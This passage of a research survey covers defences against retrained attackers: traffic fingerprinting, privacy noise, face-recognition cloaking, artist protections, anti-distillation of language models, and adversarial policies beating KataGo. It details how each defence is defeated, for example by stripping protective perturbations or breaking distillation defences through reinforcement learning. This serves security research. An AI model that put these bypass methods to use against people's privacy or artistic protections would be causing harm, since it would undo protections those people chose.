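Mockingbird uses its classifier only to decide when to stop, so the direction of the changes depends much less on that classifier's weaknesses. Two visits to the same page usually end up near different targets.

Every test of Mockingbird used an attacker that had trained on defended traffic. The table compares Mockingbird with two earlier defences: WTF-PAD, which fills long gaps between packets with dummy traffic, and Walkie-Talkie, which makes pairs of sites look alike. The attackers are two neural networks, Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN. The last column counts the attacker as correct if either of its two best guesses is right, and gives the result for the more accurate network.

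| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Deep Fingerprinting | Var-CNN | Either of two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% | 98% | – |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 72% | 40% | 44% | 97% |
| Mockingbird, familiar targets | 58% | 42% | 35% | 56% |
| Mockingbird, unfamiliar targets | 58% | 58% | 62% | 72% |

"Familiar" targets are sites that Mockingbird's own classifier was trained on. Rahman and colleagues regard the results with unfamiliar targets as the more cautious estimate of security. Walkie-Talkie looks strong only when the attacker has a single guess, because it mostly leaves a choice between two sites. Mockingbird spreads the confusion across more sites, but 62% is still far above the 1% or so that random guessing would achieve among 95 sites. Repeated visits also help the attacker. After five visits to the same site, an attacker who kept only the sites that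 made its top ten every time was left with just the correct site in 36% of cases with unfamiliar targets.

Mockingbird would also be hard to deploy, since it needs the whole traffic sequence before the page loads. Tor would have to maintain a database of recent visits for users to download.

These figures are from 2019 and 2020 and are based on the assumption that the user visits only sites on the attacker's list. Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that many such attacks do much worse under realistic conditions, but this finding doesn't make an oblivious test more informative.

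### Why retraining works

Suppose a classifier scores each user by the number of Boston apps they have rated minus the number of Seattle apps. Every Boston user scores +5 and every Seattle user scores −5, so the classifier guesses the city from the sign. Each city has the same number of users, and adding or removing one of these ratings moves the score by one point.

To fool this classifier with the smallest change, a defender moves Boston users to −1 and Seattle users to +1, which takes six changes per user. The classifier is then always wrong, so an attacker could reverse its answers. To prevent this, the defender alters only half of the users, chosen at random. This takes an average of three changes per user, and the old classifier is right exactly half the time.

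An attacker who retrains on the altered profiles finds four scores instead of two. Scores of +5 and −5 still indicate the class that matches their sign, while +1 and −1 indicate the opposite class, so the retrained attacker is right every time. The random choice hides nothing because no genuine profile would score +1 or −1.

The defender can defeat this attacker by moving half of the Boston users to −5 and half of the Seattle users to +5. Each score is then equally likely to come from either city, so no classifier can beat 50% accuracy. This raises the average number of changes per user from three to five, and no defence can make the scores completely uninformative with fewer. A search for the smallest change that fools one classifier won't find this defence, because it stops at that classifier's boundary.

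Real profiles have thousands of entries, so an altered profile can differ from genuine ones in many ways. With enough training data, a neural network can learn to detect these differences by itself. Mockingbird held up better than ordinary adversarial noise, plausibly because it moves traffic towards real recordings of other sites. But it stops changing the traffic once it fools its own classifier, usually before the imitation is complete.

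The attacker also needs labelled examples of defended data. If the defence is public, the attacker can make these without any labelled examples from victims. An eavesdropper can record its own visits to the sites of interest through the defended version of Tor. Someone who infers cities from ratings can run AttriGuard on the profiles of people who disclose their city. A membership attacker can wrap its shadow models in MemGuard.

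Keeping the defender's classifier secret may not stop an attacker from retraining against the defence. AttriGuard worked nearly as well when the defender and attacker trained their classifiers on different users, so an attacker can probably train a substitute for the defender's classifier and use it to generate similar noise.

### Larger noise, randomness and the exact game

Jia and Gong expected an arms race, and in their later chapter they suggest several ways for the defender to respond. They speculate that even robust classifiers will always be vulnerable to large enough noise. The Boston example supports this, since five changes per user succeeded where three failed. However, larger noise makes the data less useful, and these defences were attractive mainly because they reduced its usefulness only slightly. Jia and Gong also propose designing the noise to fool several classifiers at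 once. This should help against an attacker whose classifier is unknown, but an attacker can retrain on that noise as well.

AttriGuard, MemGuard and Mockingbird all use randomness. This prevents an attacker from simply reversing the defence, but it protects against retraining only if the attacker can't tell altered data from genuine data.

The remaining reply is that a defence built against the best response would be too expensive to compute. Jia and Gong write out the exact problem. Let f(x′ | x) be the probability that the defender releases profile x′ when the true profile is x, and let P(s, x) be the share of users who have private attribute s and profile x. An attacker who knows both can make the best possible guess for every released profile, so the defender should choose f to

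minimise Σ over x′ of [ max over s of Σ over x of P(s, x) f(x′ | x) ],

subject to a limit on the average change. The sum is the success rate of a perfectly retrained attacker. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely when it is small. But if there are only 100 apps, and each is either unrated or has one to five stars, there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible profiles and f has 6²⁰⁰ entries, a number with 156 digits. The exact method is practical for hiding a single location, where the data have only one dimension.

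One approximation groups similar profiles into clusters and solves the problem for the clusters. With 200 clusters, it changed the ratings far more than AttriGuard did, and it lost the guarantee against the attacker's best response. Differential privacy gives a guarantee without solving this game, but the version Jia and Gong tested also needed much more noise than AttriGuard to reduce the attackers they tried to the same accuracy.

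Jia and Gong also considered applying AttriGuard's shortcut to the exact problem, which means choosing among a few representative changes for one user at a time. They found that the objective becomes a constant, so every choice within the budget scores the same. If only one true profile is possible, an attacker who knows this can ignore the released profile, so noise doesn't affect its guess. Noise makes a best-responding attacker less successful only when users with different private attributes end up with the same released profile, and a defender can't arrange that by looking at one user at a time.

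## What if the protected data cannot be changed after release?

A defender who adds noise to live traffic can change the noise once an attacker has retrained. Someone who adds noise to a photograph before posting it can't change the copies that others have downloaded, so the noise has to work against every model that anyone might later train on those copies.

### How Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs

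Fawkes and LowKey are tools for people who post pictures of themselves and don't want a company to use those pictures to recognise them. A typical face recogniser uses a feature extractor, a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers and gives similar lists for pictures of the same person. The company scrapes named pictures from the web and stores each picture's list with the name. When it gets a new picture, perhaps from a street camera, it finds the closest stored list and returns the name stored with it. The user has no control over the new picture, so both tools alter the pictures that the company will scrape.

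Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fawkes*, moves the user's picture towards that of a different-looking person. If x is the user's picture, t is the other person's and Φ is the feature extractor, Fawkes looks for the change δ that will

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(t), subject to |δ| < ρ,

where |δ| measures how visible the change is and ρ is the limit. People still see the user, but a recogniser trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong features for that name, so it gives an unaltered picture of the user someone else's name. Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection however the company trained its model, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

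*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) moves each picture as far as possible from the original, as measured by four feature extractors at once, with a penalty for visible changes. It does not use a target person. It measures the distance both with and without blurring, so that the changes survive some smoothing. In the paper's test on celebrity photographs, Fawkes did much worse than its designers had reported. The table shows how often each service recognised the user.

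| Service | Unaltered pictures stored | Fawkes pictures stored | LowKey pictures stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the original test of Fawkes on commercial services used only 50 stored pictures. They also note that Microsoft's service updates its model on the stored pictures, and LowKey still fooled it. Training on altered pictures is therefore not enough to defeat the protection, because the model must also learn that an altered picture and an unaltered one can show the same person.

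### How a face recogniser can recover

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's pictures in the recogniser's database, which held 70% of the pictures. They then measured how often the recogniser got the person's remaining, unaltered pictures wrong, averaged over 20 celebrities. With WebFace, a standard extractor, the error rate was 55 to 77% depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

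A trainer who knows about the tools can use them to make training examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on the pictures of half the celebrities, then fine-tuned WebFace to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. They only had to run the tools, without seeing how they worked. Afterwards, the error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average user. This is easier than making a classifier robust in general, because the changes in the stored pictures can't be adapted to the new model.

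The trainer can also learn to detect altered pictures. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people and tested on pictures of 20 others missed almost no altered pictures and raised almost no false alarms (99.8% recall and 99.8% precision). Detection helps the trainer only if unaltered pictures of the user are also available, which they often are. In another test, a single unaltered picture among the protected ones was enough to defeat the tools.

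A third trainer knows nothing about the tools and adopts better models as they appear. The original Fawkes raised the error rate substantially only for WebFace, the model it was built to fool. An updated version from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target and fooled several other extractors, but failed against MagFace, a face model published that March. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces without any altered pictures.

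These results show that the tools don't carry over to unfamiliar models, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker gains by waiting for newer ones, because CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey and MagFace was already public when the Fawkes update appeared. The researchers' test of ordinary image classifiers is more direct evidence. Adversarial examples built to fool four leading models from 2015 also fooled other models of that time, but had almost no effect on later ones.

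### Why there is no arms race

Let A(t) be the set of attackers that someone could build by time t. It only grows, because old methods remain available. If the user released a picture under defence d, the best attack on it has success

max over a in A(t) of U(a,d),

which can never fall as t increases. In an ordinary arms race, the defender would respond with a better d. Here, a better tool protects only new pictures, and the trainer can leave those out of its database. If the pictures from any one period are enough to recognise someone, that person is only as safe as the weakest tool they ever used. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues protected half of a user's pictures with the original Fawkes and half with the update, the error rate on the update's own target model fell from 100% to 6%.

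They add that most people had unaltered pictures online before any of these tools existed, so a trainer could use those alone. They also consider a tool that adds secret randomness for each user, so that training on one person's pictures doesn't help with another's. Nobody had built one, and it would still be vulnerable to better models.

*FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes a partial solution. Other people upload decoys, pictures altered so that a recogniser confuses them with the user. A search then returns the decoys instead of the old pictures. Two to four decoys for each old picture were enough with access to the recogniser's model. More decoys and larger changes cut identification by Microsoft's service to below 10%. But a company can avoid the decoys by ignoring pictures posted after a certain date.

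### Information that ages, and collectors who don't bother

The argument assumes that old data stay useful. Suppose instead that the value of some information to an attacker halves every h years, and that the chance of someone breaking the defence is the same each year, with even odds of a break within m years. If the defence is worthless once broken, the share of the total value that it keeps from the attacker is, on average,

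m / (m + h).

For a plan that loses half its value every week, a defence with an m of one year prevents about 98% of the harm. If h is ten years, the same defence prevents only 9%. Faces are closer to the second case, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. The inability to change data after release is therefore a decisive objection for faces, but not for everything people publish.

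Most collectors may never try to get round the defence, which helps if each does a separate, limited amount of harm. It helps much less if one of them sells a search service to everybody else, as some face-recognition companies do. A collector can also defeat the defence by accident, through a routine upgrade, as the case of the waiting trainer shows. Robustness doesn't have to make the service worse for other people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a more robust model, used the second model on fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures, and kept MagFace's accuracy.

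A weak tool may still be worth using for someone who would post the pictures anyway, but it can harm someone who would otherwise have kept them private.

### Protection tools for artists

Artists face a similar problem when someone fine-tunes an image generator on their work to imitate their style. Glaze and Mist slightly alter pictures to disrupt this, and Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake pictures of people, can do the same. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists and asked people to compare its output with imitations based on unprotected art. If protection made no difference, people would prefer the imitation based on protected art half the time.

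Even when nobody tried to get round Glaze, online workers preferred the imitation trained on protected pictures to the one trained on unprotected pictures 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning setup. They also tried ordinary image-processing methods that predated the protections, and the best single method raised the median across artists to above 40% for each protection tool. The judges were not artists, and protection varied a lot between artists, but an artist can't check how well a picture is protected before posting it. Glaze's developers later released a version aimed at these methods, which doesn't help with pictures already online.

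Nightshade is meant to damage the generator itself, in the hope of making scraping without permission risky. According to *Nightshade* (2023), around 100 altered pictures can spoil a model's output for one prompt, and the damage spreads to related ideas. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public protection tools to generate examples and trained a model to recognise the changes. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms, and could also remove the changes. If a collector only detected the pictures and threw them away, the artist would still be partly protected, but removal lets the collector use them.

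By 2026, collectors no longer needed a specialised model. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated six schemes, some of them watermarks, using general image models that they did not adjust for each scheme. These models outperformed specialised attacks in all four comparisons. The researchers also tried to make two protections withstand their attack by including it in the design, but failed both times. More capable image models removed the changes more effectively, so the protection on pictures posted today is likely to become easier to remove.

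### Unlearnable data

"Unlearnable examples" are data altered so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary data. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting what a model can learn after someone has scraped the data. Many tests alter the whole training set, which is unrealistic if the trainer has other sources. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that existing methods protect less when only part of the data is altered. The trainer may still gain little from the altered part. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), adding altered pictures to unaltered ones raised accuracy only slightly.

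Results against trainers who adapt are mixed. One adaptation is adversarial training, in which the trainer adds small changes of their own to the pictures. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) found that two methods designed to resist adversarial training work only while the trainer's changes are less than half the size of the defender's. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a more durable method, which tries to raise the error rate of the best possible classifier. Adversarial training on data protected this way reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than training on the original data. This is real protection against adversarial training, but the defender can't change the released data if a trainer finds a better method.

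### Copying a model from its answers

A company that sells access to a model can't take back the answers the model has given. Customers can collect these answers and use them to train their own model, which is called distillation. The original model is called the teacher and the copy is called the student. The company can alter the answers before releasing them to make the student worse, but it has to keep them useful to ordinary customers.

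Independent random noise is a poor way to do this because it averages out. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) judge a defence by the error of the best copier in a given class, which is a retrained test in the sense used here. For one class of functions with two inputs, independent noise lets the copier's error fall roughly as 1/√n after n queries, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many queries. If the noise is strongly correlated across queries, the error might fall only as n^−0.1, and the same reduction would take ten billion times as many queries. Wang and colleagues conclude that good defences need noise that depends on the queries.

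Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shifts the teacher's choices towards tokens that should harm a student, using a small stand-in student to estimate the harm. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, express the general idea as follows. If v(x,y) is how much answer y to question x would help a student, and the undefended teacher gives that answer with probability π(y|x), the defended teacher gives it with probability proportional to

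π(y|x) · exp(−λ v(x,y)),

where λ is the strength of the defence. The copier's best response is to multiply the weight of each answer by exp(η v(x,y)) during training, where η is how strongly it favours helpful answers. With η = λ, the two factors cancel and the copier gets the original distribution back. In practice, the copier has to estimate v and has only a limited number of answers, so the cancellation is imperfect.

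Allouah and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their adaptive copier only reweighted answers it already had. They also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small student.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
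| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Antidistillation sampling looks better when the student doesn't adapt to the defence, but loses that advantage once it does. On the harder MATH problems, both defences held the non-adaptive student to 9%, while the adaptive student reached 13%, compared with 15% without a defence.

The result also depends on how many answers the copier can collect. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that simple cleaning of the collected text already recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three mildest settings tested for antidistillation sampling, collecting twice as many answers as there were questions almost removed the defence's effect. Libon and colleagues argue that a tester should let the copier collect these extra answers, because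 legitimate customers will also ask again when the defence gives them a wrong answer.

As with face recognition, a copier can undo the defence without meaning to. Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct answers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because it had made the teacher so bad. The students were small models and the tasks were all mathematical, so the size of the effect in large commercial models is uncertain.

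Companies also withhold information by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues found that training a student model on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini worked about as well as training it on the full reasoning, once reinforcement learning followed.

Newer defences try to damage the answers less. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that antidistillation sampling can produce meaningless fragments or switch languages partway through an answer, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make the changes harder to detect. The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) kept working after an automatic paraphraser rewrote the answers, though paraphrasing is a much weaker adaptation than further training.

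Model answers probably lose value faster than photographs of faces, because better models keep replacing the ones that produced them. A defence that delays a copier by a year could therefore be worthwhile, but reinforcement learning causes no such delay because it is already a standard step. Javaheri and colleagues think a more promising defence would look for suspicious patterns across many queries and block the copier before it has collected enough answers. They say existing systems of this kind seem to detect copying only afterwards, and that copiers make detection harder by spreading their queries over many accounts.

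## What happens when a game-playing attacker is retrained against a hardened opponent?

Games are useful for studying retraining because every game has a clear result, and an attacker can play as many practice games as its owner can afford. The defender can also keep improving the program under attack, known as the victim, whereas someone who has posted a photograph can't improve its protection afterwards. Researchers have run many rounds of attack and defence in games and recorded what each side spent.

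### How to train an adversarial policy

Many strong game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and both sides improve. An adversarial policy instead practises against a copy of the victim whose weights never change. It gets a reward for winning and a penalty for losing.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Suppose that in state s the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v, and that the game then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, v). If the frozen victim chooses v with probability π(v | s), the attacker faces

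T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ over v of π(v | s) T(s′ | s, a, v).

Because the victim is frozen, the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning. It can learn enough from practice games without knowing the victim's policy, π. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

Their attackers observed only the victim's actions. The Go attackers described below could also run the victim's neural network on any board position and read its output, though they couldn't see its weights. When searching ahead, they used the network to predict the victim's moves.

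### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned simple sports by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Their adversarial blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position and still won 87% of its games, compared with 48% for a normal blocker.

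Blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so the runner's unfamiliarity with opponents on the ground can't alone explain its losses. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, because the blocker had been winning through what the runner saw, without touching it.

Fine-tuning the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle normal blockers. Mixing in games against a normal blocker mostly prevented this, although that blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

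Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the hardened runners. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runners, winning at least as often as the original adversary had before the fine-tuning. They also beat the original runner. The researchers found the change of tactics encouraging because fine-tuning seemed to have stopped attacks that work only by confusing the runner. They suggested training against a larger and more varied set of adversaries, having tested one round of hardening on one runner.

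### A patch for KataGo

The robots were mediocre athletes, so a more capable victim might have had fewer weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

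The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a rule that forbids it to pass until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program in an oblivious test, meaning that it had not been retrained against the patch. The patched program was about as strong as before in normal play.

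They then trained a new adversary from scratch, first against early versions of the patched program, then against stronger ones as the adversary improved. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. None of the wins against the program without search relied on the passing trick. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

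This "cyclic" attack worked just as well on KataGo without the patch. It won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

The flipped bit and the adversarial noise in earlier sections failed because an attacker could learn to undo them. The passing rule still works as Wang and colleagues designed it. Retraining succeeded because KataGo had another serious weakness, and an attacker with a frozen copy of KataGo could search for it.

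### Three attempts to harden KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its practice games to start from hand-made positions that contained the cyclic attack. By May 2023 the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary, which then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues asked whether more of this training would help, and also tested two other defences. The 92% win rate mentioned earlier comes without a search budget, which makes a large difference.

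Tseng and colleagues found two attacks against the December 2023 version of KataGo. One was a new variant of the cyclic attack. The other was the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo's developer added examples of both to the training positions. By May 2024, the cyclic variant's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits. The retraining gap at that level of search was therefore at least 72 percentage points.

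Their next defence was iterated adversarial training, which automates this arms race. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then fine-tuned the adversary against the new victim. Only 18% of the victim's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play so that the victim wouldn't forget how to play normal Go. After nine rounds, the victim could beat all the adversaries it had trained against if it used a moderate amount of search. They then tested it against a final adversary from the same series and two new ones that had never played the intermediate victims.

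The third defence was a new architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might stop it from recognising large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

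The table gives each attacker's win rate against a victim using a stated amount of search. The cost column gives the compute used to train the attacker, and any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
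| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic variant | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from an early checkpoint | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from the original cyclic | 512 | 9% | 91% |
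| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the original cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues revised this to 10% after re-estimating how much computation KataGo's training had used.

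The transformer's figure is as high as 467% partly because Tseng and colleagues had trained that program for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip), compared with about 41,500 for the May 2024 version of KataGo. The attacker's total also includes 2,223 GPU-days for the original cyclic adversary, which Wang and colleagues had already trained. Fine-tuning it took another 409. The experiment is good evidence that convolution doesn't cause the weakness, but it doesn't show that the attack takes little compute compared with training the victim.

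### What nine rounds improved

Hardening made KataGo more difficult to beat when it searched deeply. The two fresh adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where the original cyclic adversary had beaten the unhardened program 97% of the time. More training didn't help them much. Hardening gave KataGo no such advantage at low search. One fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unhardened program.

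The last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so even very extensive search does not remove the weakness. The hardened program also lost some general strength. At 4,096 visits each, the unhardened KataGo beat it in 66% of games by playing normal Go.

A test against a retrained attacker can easily mislead, as the intermediate rounds show. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the victims they had trained on, so a defender who stopped at one of those rounds might have concluded that the program was now robust. But the ninth adversary beat all of those victims, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

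All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, differing mainly in the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A human who can defend against one can defend against them all, but KataGo doesn't generalise in the same way. Its developer explains why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work. Rings vary in size, weak points, the state of the group inside and many other respects, so there are enormously many combinations. KataGo gets little practice with them because rings are rare in self-play. An adversary finds one or two of the many flaws more or less by chance and doesn't need to find others. The developer adds that search fixes the gift attack more easily because KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead to detect the problem.

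### Training-compute robustness

Since none of the defences stopped retraining, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much it costs. They call this training-compute robustness. In the notation used here, for a chosen success rate s, it is

C(s,d) = min over a of cost(a), subject to U(a,d) ≥ s,

where cost(a) is the computation needed to train attacker a. The attacker may not use more computation per move than the victim does, which rules out winning simply by searching deeper. Dividing C by the cost of training the victim gives the relative version.

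This measure counts only the resources an attacker needs, on the assumption that the attacker will retrain. A patch that stops every existing adversary but leaves C unchanged adds no protection against an attacker willing to use that amount. Whether a high C counts as security depends on how much a win is worth to the attacker.

At s = 50%, C can't exceed the cost of training the victim, because anyone who repeats that training gets an equally strong player that wins half the time. An attacker who copies the victim's weights has no training cost. An adversarial policy is therefore interesting when it costs less to train than the victim did and doesn't copy the weights. The May 2024 version of KataGo, playing with 65,536 visits, lost 56% of games to an attacker that cost 9% as much to train, so its relative robustness at s = 50% is at most 9%. The best adversary won only 42% of games against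 the program hardened over nine rounds at the same number of visits, so that result doesn't set a limit at s = 50%.

An experiment can show that C is at most some amount, but a failed attack doesn't show that C is higher than the amount used. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues say they can't tell whether their fresh adversaries would have had a similar breakthrough with more training.

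The compute an attacker needs also depends on whether it can start from an earlier adversary. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version was fine-tuned from one trained the year before, which took only 293 GPU-days, under 1% of the compute used to train the victim. The table's 9% includes the earlier training. If earlier adversaries are public, the smaller figure is more relevant to the next attacker.

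A person can also copy an attack without training anything. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert later imitated the adversary trained against the May 2024 version and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Other attacks were harder to copy. One took over 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the expert never made the gift attack work at 256 visits or more.

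Across the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack took 8 to 85 GPU-days per round, while finding a new one took 238 to 1,195. A defender who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them has to do both. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, so that a victim can train against far more than nine.

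### A guarantee that training will converge

Retraining the victim and the attacker in turn may never produce a robust player. In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that always plays rock loses to an attacker that always plays paper. The victim can learn to play scissors, but then the attacker switches to rock, and the cycle repeats. The robust strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability, and a victim that always trains fully against the latest attacker never settles on it.

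*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that a different schedule avoids this problem. At each step, the attacker finds its best response to the current victim, and the victim then makes one small adjustment. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the victim plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the attacker's best response is paper. The victim then plays rock slightly less often, and the attacker finds its new best response before the victim adjusts again.

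Write E(d) for the success of the best attacker against victim d, which is max over a of U(a,d). If d₁ to d_T are the victims at each step, the theorem states that after enough steps

(1/T) Σ E(dₜ) ≤ min over d of E(d) + δ,

where δ is any chosen margin above zero. The average victim is then almost as robust as the most robust victim possible, even if the attacker retrains. The number of steps grows as 1/δ², so halving the margin takes about four times as many.

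Finding a full best response at every step takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result when both sides make small adjustments but the attacker learns much faster. The attacker's learning rate is proportional to δ⁴ and the victim's to δ⁸. With δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the attacker's learning rate is 10,000 times the victim's.

The guarantee has demanding conditions:

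- The proof treats each policy as a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, so it doesn't cover neural networks.
- The number of steps grows with the number of states. The growth is only polynomial, but Go has about 10¹⁷² states.
- The starting positions must cover the states that matter. The proof uses a "mismatch coefficient", which compares how often play reaches each state with how often games start there. If every game starts from an empty board, as in ordinary Go, this coefficient is infinite and the theorem promises nothing.
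- The result is about the average over all the victims produced during training. The method therefore picks one of them at random at the end, weighted by learning rate, instead of keeping the last.

The theorem also doesn't establish how robust the best possible victim is. In a game that favours the attacker, even that victim will lose often.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a version of poker small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best response. Training against that best response gave the least exploitable victim. They also tested simulated sumo wrestlers controlled by neural networks, where they had to train a new attacker against each finished victim. The attacker did worse against the victim trained with a faster-learning opponent than against victims trained by self-play or with an opponent that learned at the same speed. This is a proper test against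 a retrained attacker, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, so a better attacker might still exist.

### Other games

Another way to avoid cycling through the same strategies is to train against a population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of those already in it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PSRO and a related method, league training, on the video game Street Fighter. Both produced players that were less exploitable than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

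Results from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, are more encouraging. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained best-response agents against frozen versions of a self-play program called Solly. In a small three-player version of the game, these agents averaged a reward of about 1.0 per round against an early version of Solly, but only about 0.25 against more advanced ones. Longer self-play made Solly harder to exploit, whereas the transformer Go program in Tseng and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable to the cyclic attack as it trained. This version of Liar's Poker is a far smaller game than Go, which may explain some of the difference.

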